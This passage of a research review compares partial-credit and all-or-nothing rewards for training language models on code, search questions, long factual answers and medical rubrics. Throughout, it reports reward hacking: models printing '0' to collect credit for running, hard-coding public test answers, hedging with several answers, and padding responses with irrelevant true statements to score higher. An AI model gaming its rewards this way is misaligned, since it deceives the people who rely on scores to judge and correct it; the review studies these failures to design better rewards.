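This can be the better policy under that reward. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes with probability q. Its average reward is

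p + 0.2 × (1 − p − q)

A program that prints "0" never crashes, so it always earns at least 0.2. This beats an honest attempt whenever the attempt is more than four times as likely to crash as to pass. For example, an attempt with a 5% chance of passing and a 40% chance of crashing averages 0.16, so a safe failure earns more than an honest attempt, as with confidence reward hacking. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the same attempt averages 0.05 and printing "0" earns nothing.

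Making the credit smaller offers little protection, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. When every program in a group fails, a credit of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.2.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

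Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so the difference there could be chance. The gap on Codeforces is much larger, but it comes from 105 problems and a single all-or-nothing run. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests.

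Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a more generous version of the same idea. A program earns 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. They chose these stages because about a quarter of the failed programs in their earlier tests of code models printed nothing, sometimes because they calculated a value without printing it.

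However, a program that just prints "0" also earns 0.6. The total reward weights this score by 0.6 and a security check by 0.4. Printing "0" is secure, so the total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a correct and secure program.

Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python 60% of the time, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. It was also the only version to pass any tests, with one program passing at least one test. Two other versions wrote valid Python 15% and 25% of the time. They present the work as a pilot and list a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward among their next steps. Without that comparison, the results can't show that staged credit helped and so don't contradict the two larger studies.

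### Giving hard tests more weight

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for giving code partial credit. Their method, VeRPO, combines the test weights described earlier with an all-or-nothing reward, and they used it to train Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems. When the model had one attempt at each problem, VeRPO's average score across six benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than that of GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. When it had up to four attempts, with test results after each, the lead was 3.1 points.

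The largest gain was on Codeforces, where VeRPO solved 40.4% of problems and ordinary GRPO solved 31.6%. The table breaks down the results by component for the setting that allows several attempts.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% | 43.3% |
| All-or-nothing, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.7% | 30.6% | 44.3% |
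| Share of tests alone | 29.4% | 29.6% | 43.5% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| All-or-nothing plus share of tests | 35.8% | 32.0% | 44.3% |
| All-or-nothing plus VeRPO's weighted tests | 40.4% | 33.1% | 45.7% |

About three of the nine points VeRPO gains on Codeforces come from changes other than partial credit. VeRPO also leaves out the division by the spread and gives a higher reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts, and the second row includes these changes without any credit for individual tests. Adding the plain share of tests passed to that version raises the score by about one point, while adding the weighted tests instead raises it by nearly six.

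Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both find little benefit in rewarding the plain share of tests passed. On its own, that reward did worse than the all-or-nothing reward on three of Wang and colleagues' five ablation benchmarks. The two studies disagree about whether better weights can fix it. Li and colleagues set their weights before training and used no separate all-or-nothing reward. VeRPO recalculates its weights as the model improves, corrects for the number of easy tests and keeps an all-or-nothing reward.

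Weighting could reduce the credit for a slow program that passes every easy test but runs out of time on the large ones, but it can't give credit to a nearly correct program that fails every test. VeRPO's biggest gains also came from training with several attempts, which Li and colleagues didn't try. In the single-attempt setting that both studies used, VeRPO's average gain was 1.3 points, which is small enough that it would take repeated training runs to confirm.

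### Credit that depends on a right answer

Another way to discourage gaming is to give partial credit only when the final answer is right. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongTraceRL* on questions about long collections of documents. To answer each question, a model had to follow a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles. These articles were mixed in with distracting documents that a search agent had found while trying to answer the same question.

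A right answer earned 0.7, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for mentioning the people, places and other entities along the chain. The bonus depended on how many of them the response mentioned compared with the best response in its group. A wrong answer earned 0. In a second version, wrong answers could also earn the bonus. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
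|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| All-or-nothing reward for the final answer | 53.7 |
| Entity credit for every response | 57.1 |
| Entity credit only for right answers | 59.0 |

Entity credit improved the model even without the condition, and the condition added another 1.9 points. This added gain was uneven: the condition raised scores by about five points on each of two benchmarks but lowered the score on another by 1.4 points. With the condition, entity credit also outperformed the all-or-nothing reward in two larger models, though by only 0.9 and 1.4 points.

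Lin and colleagues attribute the drop from 59.0 to 57.1 to unconditional credit, which they say biases the model toward listing entities from the text. That incentive exists when every response in a group is wrong, because the response that names the most entities along the chain then gets the highest score. But during training, the model with unconditional credit had a lower entity score than the other model, which we would not expect if it had learned to list entities successfully. Its total reward was higher, but possibly just because wrong answers now received some credit.

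Conditional credit lets the model learn from questions it always gets right. Suppose four right answers mention 100%, 75%, 75% and 50% of the entities. Their rewards are 1, 0.925, 0.925 and 0.85, which give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An all-or-nothing reward would score all four the same, so the model would learn nothing from them. Conditional credit doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, since every response still scores 0. The improvement Lin and colleagues found must therefore come from distinguishing between right answers, not from rewarding partial progress on failed questions.

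### Exact match or word overlap in search agents

A search agent is a model that queries a search engine, reads the results and then answers. Developers often train such agents on questions with short answers, using one of two rewards. Exact match is all-or-nothing. The F1 score gives partial credit for matching words:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Luther Gulick", then "Luther Halsey Gulick" scores 0 on exact match and 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8 on F1. But F1 gives 0.67 to "14 March 1880" when the right date is 14 March 1879.

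F1 can also encourage a model to hedge by offering several answers. Suppose the reference is a single word, and the model has two candidate words with a 50% and a 30% chance of being right. Giving only the likelier one scores 0.50 on average. Giving both scores 0.67 if either is right, for an average of 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53. Giving both scores higher on average whenever the second candidate is more than half as likely as the first, whereas under exact match it always scores zero.

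Experiments have given conflicting results about which reward works better. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that F1 improved average performance by up to 52.6% over exact match in a 7-billion-parameter model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found exact match better in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, then found F1 better in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven sets of questions.

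| Study and model | Exact-match reward | F1 reward | F1 with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Xu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues: Qwen3.5-0.8B, mean of three runs | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the F1-trained models increasingly failed to give a final answer, while the accuracy of the answers they did give stayed fairly stable. The researchers point out that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one. But the same is true of exact match, so this can't by itself explain why F1 training did worse. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more than exact match does, because many wrong answers share a word with the reference and so earn partial credit.

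Xu and colleagues' extra terms subtract 0.1 if the model doesn't search and 0.1 if it doesn't answer. With these penalties, training on F1 outperformed training on exact match. But they didn't report results for exact match with the same penalties, so the advantage may come from the penalties rather than from partial credit.

Jayadas and colleagues also found that the reward affected whether the model finished, but in their experiments exact match led to more unfinished attempts. On questions that needed several facts, the models trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for those trained on F1. With a third reward, which gave at least 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, the rate was 5.0%. The exact-match models were no less accurate when they did finish. Among completed attempts with two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared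 with 37.8% for the F1 models.

The reward also changed how often the models used the search tool. In the longest F1 run, tool calls per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, while in the matching exact-match run they ended at 6.2, close to where they started.

Exact match came last in all three sets of runs after 180 steps, which would happen by chance one time in 27. But training with exact match may just be slower, since one exact-match run rose from 24.9% to 31.8% when training continued to 310 steps, slightly above one of the two partial-credit rewards.

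The training algorithm might explain part of the conflict. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO, which compares responses within a group, with five responses per question. Early in training, fewer than 5% of responses matched exactly, so at least three-quarters of the groups gave no training signal under the exact-match reward. Xu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which doesn't make this comparison, and their larger models probably produced exact matches more often. No experiment has yet varied these factors together, but the result from *R1-Searcher* shows that model size alone doesn't explain the conflict.

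The strictness of the check matters too. *ZeroSearch* (2025) used F1 because, in early experiments with exact match, the model wrote very long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. Under a strict exact match, any extra word makes the score 0, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. That would let a model list any number of candidates without penalty.

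### Success and gaming, but seldom uncertainty

These experiments measure how often models succeed and sometimes how they exploit the reward, but seldom what they do when unsure. None of the four code studies tracked stated confidence or gave the model credit for declining a problem it couldn't solve. The search studies come closer by counting missing answers, but an answer may be missing because the search ran out of space rather than because the model recognized that it didn't know.

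The rewards for search agents do suggest what to expect:

| Reward | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0, or more if some words match | 0 |
| F1 with 0.1 for correct format | usually at least 0.1 | 0 |
| F1 with penalties for inaction | 0, or more if some words match | −0.1 |

Unlike a three-valued reward, none of these rewards ranks a missing answer above a wrong one, and the last two usually rank it below. Based on the earlier abstention experiments, we expect agents trained with these rewards to guess when their searches fail, but we can't tell from higher scores whether they do. The 16-try score for code has the same limitation, because it counts a problem as solved if one program passes every test, even if the model presented 15 wrong programs with equal confidence.

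## Training experiments on long answers: judging the whole against adding up the parts

The tests for a program exist before the model writes it, but in a long written answer the model decides how many claims to make, and a second model usually has to judge them. The judge can score each claim or criterion separately, in which case the reward adds up the scores, or it can give one verdict on the whole answer or on a group of criteria. In this section, partial credit means credit for parts of an answer.

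### Whole answers against separate claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for factual answers, training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real chat requests that call for checkable facts. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), described earlier, is 1 unless the response contradicts documents from the web, so "I don't know" also earns 1. They saved up to ten web pages for each request in advance, and a larger Qwen model compared each response with the most relevant passages.

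The rival reward used VeriScore, which splits a response into claims, looks for evidence on each one and calculates the share supported. A third run used a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test whether the answers remain useful, using a judge to compare them with a reference model's answers to the same general requests.

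| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Both factual rewards greatly reduced false claims, but the model trained with VeriScore lost nearly a quarter of its AlpacaEval score. The loss was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with VeriScore and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, about half the usual length, to limit the damage to general usefulness. Training for the usual length might have removed more false claims, but it would probably have lowered the AlpacaEval score further.

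Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate. Correcting the factual error in one response raised its rating by only 0.1, so such ratings give a model little reward for getting facts right.

In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims the model stopped making were therefore false. The test was stricter than the training reward because it counted a claim as false unless evidence supported it, so the model couldn't have done well by replacing contradicted claims with ones that no document mentions.

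On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame, and attempted the rest even though abstaining earned full marks. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers it withheld.

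### Short answers and irrelevant truths

The Binary RAR judge is instructed not to count missing information as an error, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to write very little. In one of Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model wrote very little and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

The penalty discourages very short answers because the original model rarely wrote them. The right strength seems to depend on the model. The main Qwen3-8B run used a strength of 0.001 without collapsing, while the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so the failed test presumably involved the smaller model.

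When the reward was VeriScore instead, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models gamed it by padding answers with true but irrelevant statements and by hedging with general claims that are hard to get wrong. Given the same request, their VeriScore-trained model wrote in generalities, while the Binary RAR model gave detailed, structured guidance.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured this by adding the terms of their reward one at a time. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on examples of factual reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions. The three terms are the share of claims that are true, a bonus for the number of true claims, and a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The win rate in the table comes from a stronger judge, GPT-4o, which also compared the answers with the original model's.

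| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share true | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share true, small detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share true, preference bonus | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
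| All three, large detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The theory left open whether a reward for the share of true claims would lead to padding or to very short answers. Here, the model made slightly fewer claims but more true ones, and the judge still liked its answers less. The detail bonus improved both factual measures but made the answers even worse, because the model added general facts that didn't address the question. The model in the table whose answers the judge liked least scored highest on the factual measures.

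The preference bonus is an all-or-nothing verdict on the whole answer. Adding it to the share of true claims raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered the share of supported claims by less than two. Judging the whole answer therefore fixed much of the problem caused by rewarding separate claims, although a large detail bonus brought the problem back. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers, so these results depend on how well the automated judges recognise truth and relevance.

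### An independent comparison of the two rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward as baselines for their own method. Their test score is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that evidence supports and the ratio of supported claims to the number a good answer should contain. A model therefore can't score well by making very few claims, even if they are all accurate. The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

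| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards led to nearly equal scores for every model, and neither improved the two smaller Qwen models much. This is hard to reconcile with the original result for biographies. If the share of false claims falls sharply while the number of correct claims holds steady, this score must rise, however many claims an answer is expected to contain. Yet Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's biography score only from 39.9 to 40.1. The large gain in accuracy did not carry over, perhaps because of differences in training or in how claims were checked.

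The comparison is weaker evidence about usefulness. The score counts true claims whether or not they are relevant, so it can't detect the padding that lowered the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval results so much.

Luo and colleagues do show that when an answer contains many claims, withholding single claims works much better than withholding the whole response. Baselines that taught Qwen3-8B to decline requests it was likely to get wrong scored 30.2, less than half the untrained model's score. Luo and colleagues' own method uses supervised examples rather than a reward to teach the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write the answer from the reliable steps. It raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1.

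### Medical advice that scores higher and gets worse

Good advice also has to include the right things, so designers often use a rubric, a checklist that a judge applies to each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. This is additive credit, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what models learn from it.

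The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions, each with a checklist of typically 20 to 30 items. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave the responses two scores. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists written for each test question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

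Additive training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, most of the drop had happened by the first test, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9. The model also wrote about four times as much as before. Asked about a baby with a fever, it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

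The size of the drop depends on the judge. With a judge from the same model family as the training judge, the score fell from 78.0 before training to 69.8 after. With GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. All three judges showed a drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match physicians' labels almost as well as physicians match one another, with an agreement score of 0.62 against 0.65.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on example responses from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data don't explain the drop. The checklists can evidently help to pick a good response from a small set, but they did harm when the model could search for any response that increased the total score.

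### Scoring edits before any training

A designer can look for this kind of incentive without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale. The second reward column groups the criteria, as described earlier, without changing their wording. ProRubric, the paper's full method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds the failure clauses.

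| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, a response that drops its most important advice and mentions one extra medical term scores about six points higher. Grouping removes the gain from mentioning the term, and the failure clauses penalize the needless test.

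Neither method lowers the reward much when an answer leaves out the key advice, which was the original worry about additive credit. A likely reason is that most groups in the untrained model's answers are already incomplete and earn nothing, so losing another item changes the reward little.

The additive reward most strongly encouraged adding material. Adding correct information that no criterion requested raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as merely naming an item. These additions also lowered the share of answers the judge considered free of unnecessary material by 25 points.

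### The same criteria, added up or judged together

The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B with other ways of combining the criteria. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
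| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. This is good evidence that adding up credit for each criterion caused part of the loss. ProRubric did slightly better, but its lead over plain grouping was smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods still left appropriateness far below its starting level. Credit from different groups still adds up, so a model can keep earning more reward by writing more.

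Similar results for Qwen3-8B make the finding more convincing. Appropriateness was 29.5 with the additive reward, about 41 with plain grouping, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the single rating.

Results in other subjects were more mixed. The researchers scored answers in four domains on general criteria, such as putting the main request first and leaving out unnecessary material. Compared with the untrained model, additive training lowered this score by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in everyday dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and practical writing. ProRubric did better than the additive reward in all four. In science, however, rewards that kept the criteria's original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten criteria mattered there too.

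Judge models also disagree about whether longer science answers are worse. When they compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additively trained model's answer in 99% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to how complete the answer was, and GPT-5.6-luna to how focused it was.

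### Controls for length, KL penalty and weights

The trained model writes long answers, so a simpler explanation may be that the judge gives longer answers lower scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this and two other alternative explanations while keeping the additive reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
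| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, KL penalty × 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, KL penalty × 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty × 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty × 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were shorter than ProRubric's but scored almost ten points lower, so length alone can't explain the difference between the two rewards. Length may still explain part of the gap with the untrained model, whose answers were less than half as long as the shortened ones.

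The new weights tripled the value of critical items, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but they didn't help. Although better weights had helped VeRPO in the coding experiments, a long answer can earn credit for an item just by mentioning it, and a program can't pass a test that way.

A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness lost under the additive reward, but coverage then rose by less than two points over the untrained model. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning. This conclusion fits the additive runs better than the grouped ones. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric kept nearly four points of the gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness, which many designers would accept.

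### Two values or a judgement of the whole

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute much of their results to the two-valued score, arguing that it leaves no partial credit to exploit. The rubric experiments don't support this explanation. Four levels of credit per group did about as well as two (36.3 against 36.8), and so did a rating from 1 to 10. All three methods avoid scoring each item separately and adding up the results.

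Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewards between VeriScore and Binary RAR, which lets us compare the two lines of research.

| | Each claim or criterion scored separately | Group or whole answer judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | VeriScore cut off at 50%: less useful answers | Binary RAR: usefulness held. Grouped criteria: appropriateness 34.9. ProRubric: 36.8 |
| More than two values | VeriScore: AlpacaEval fell to 42.2. Additive rubric: appropriateness 26.0 | Factual rating from 0 to 10: gamed through style. Four levels per group: 36.3. Checklist rating from 1 to 10: 36.7 |

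The rewards in the left column did badly in both lines of research. VeriScore still did badly when turned into a two-valued reward, although the cut-off was lenient and gave full reward once half the claims had support. Another variant counted only contradictions as errors, as Binary RAR does, but still scored each claim separately. The model trained on it produced true statements that were less relevant. Making a reward two-valued is therefore not enough when the score is based on a count of claims.

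The results in the right column conflict. A graded judgement of the whole answer failed for factual answers but worked as well as any other reward for medical advice. One possible cause is what the judge was asked. The factual rating measured how confident the judge was that a response contained no error, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 may have reflected little more than the response's style.

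GRPO would enlarge such differences. If four error-free responses receive ratings of 8, 8, 9 and 9, dividing by the spread gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Binary RAR would score all four as 1, so the model would learn nothing from their style. But the rubric experiments used the same division without visible harm from the 1-to-10 rating, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A strict verdict on the whole answer can also give the model less to learn from. When ProRubric put every criterion into one group, the responses in about two-thirds of the sets all received the same score, so the model learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness held up, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups. Overall, these experiments support judging related items together more strongly than they support limiting the score to two values.

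### Failures that the rubric leaves out

Without a KL penalty, grouping left Qwen3-4B at least 17 points below its original appropriateness, so adding up the scores can't be the only problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) blame the contents of the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with additive credit, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. Three leading models served as a separate panel.

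Training exploited many mistakes by the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But better judging didn't solve the problem. With the rubric, panel members preferred the strong-judge run's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

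Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or checking that statements were true. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the first kind of criterion from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion pushed the model in the opposite direction from Binary RAR, which checks for errors but not omissions.

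This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect more directly by adding one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the additive reward, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping alone raised it. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case.

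The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. Adding it still shows that what a rubric leaves out can matter as much as how its criteria are combined, and that fixing both helps more than fixing either one alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues also identify a weakness that could affect grouped rubrics. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. A group that requires every item is one large criterion of this kind, so a lenient judge could turn it back into partial credit without the designer noticing.

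### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, still add up the scores for each criterion but make the total harder to exploit. At each training step, they remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for each question. They score all 16 responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, then earns its reward only some of the time.

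GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to separate test questions. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model | Medicine: full rubric / 30% removed / 50% removed | Science: full rubric / 30% removed / 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
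| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most cases, with the largest gains in science, but it only slowed the decline. Qwen3-8B's science score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria removed. With dropout, the best score during training was about two points higher in science and almost the same in medicine.

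The algebra helps explain why the benefit is limited. If each criterion is removed with probability f, a response's average lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the spread, is (1 − f) times its lead under the full rubric. Every response's lead shrinks by the same factor, so the sum still favours the same responses on average. Removing criteria also adds noise, most of all for a response whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

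Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and it improved the scores given by the stronger judge at every model size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered scores. In medicine, Qwen3-8B scored 27.0 with this weighting, compared with 28.2 with the unchanged rubric.

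Stopping earlier would have helped more than dropout did. With the full rubric, Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the late averages of every dropout run in the table. These peaks are probably slightly too high because the researchers found them on the test questions. A developer would also need to know when to stop. The training judge's score is a poor guide because it kept rising after the stronger judge's score had begun to fall, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much.

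Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. They let the model see the rubric while it writes some answers, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. In their weak-judge runs, this measure stopped improving partway through training. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

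## What released models do when they are unsure

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the reward and could see what changed, but most people use models from companies that rarely publish their full rewards. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several of these models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

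An all-or-nothing reward could teach a model to bluff like this, but so could other parts of its training. Outsiders can't retrain the model with a different reward to find out whether the reward is the cause, but they can measure how often it guesses, whether instructions change that, and how it compares with earlier models. In this section, partial credit means credit for admitting ignorance.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

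In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for the newer model. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

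The newer model was less accurate in the first test because it also withheld some correct answers, not because it knew less. When Kalai and colleagues later told both models how they would score the answers, the newer one became the more accurate of the two.

The comparison fits the theory that models learn to guess when only correct answers are rewarded, and guess less when they also get credit for abstaining. But the two models probably differ in many ways, and we can't tell from the published figures whether OpenAI changed the score for "I don't know".

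### Telling a model how it will be scored

If training has taught a model to guess, stating a penalty in the question might still change its behavior. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question first with no mention of scoring, then with an open rubric that gave 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining. These credits are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

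The table shows what the models did when the question didn't mention scoring. These percentages follow from the models' average scores with and without a penalty. The last two columns show the average score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
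| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they knew the rule, and they abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, every model's average score was negative, so it would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that the share of the model's answers that were right was below the threshold, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

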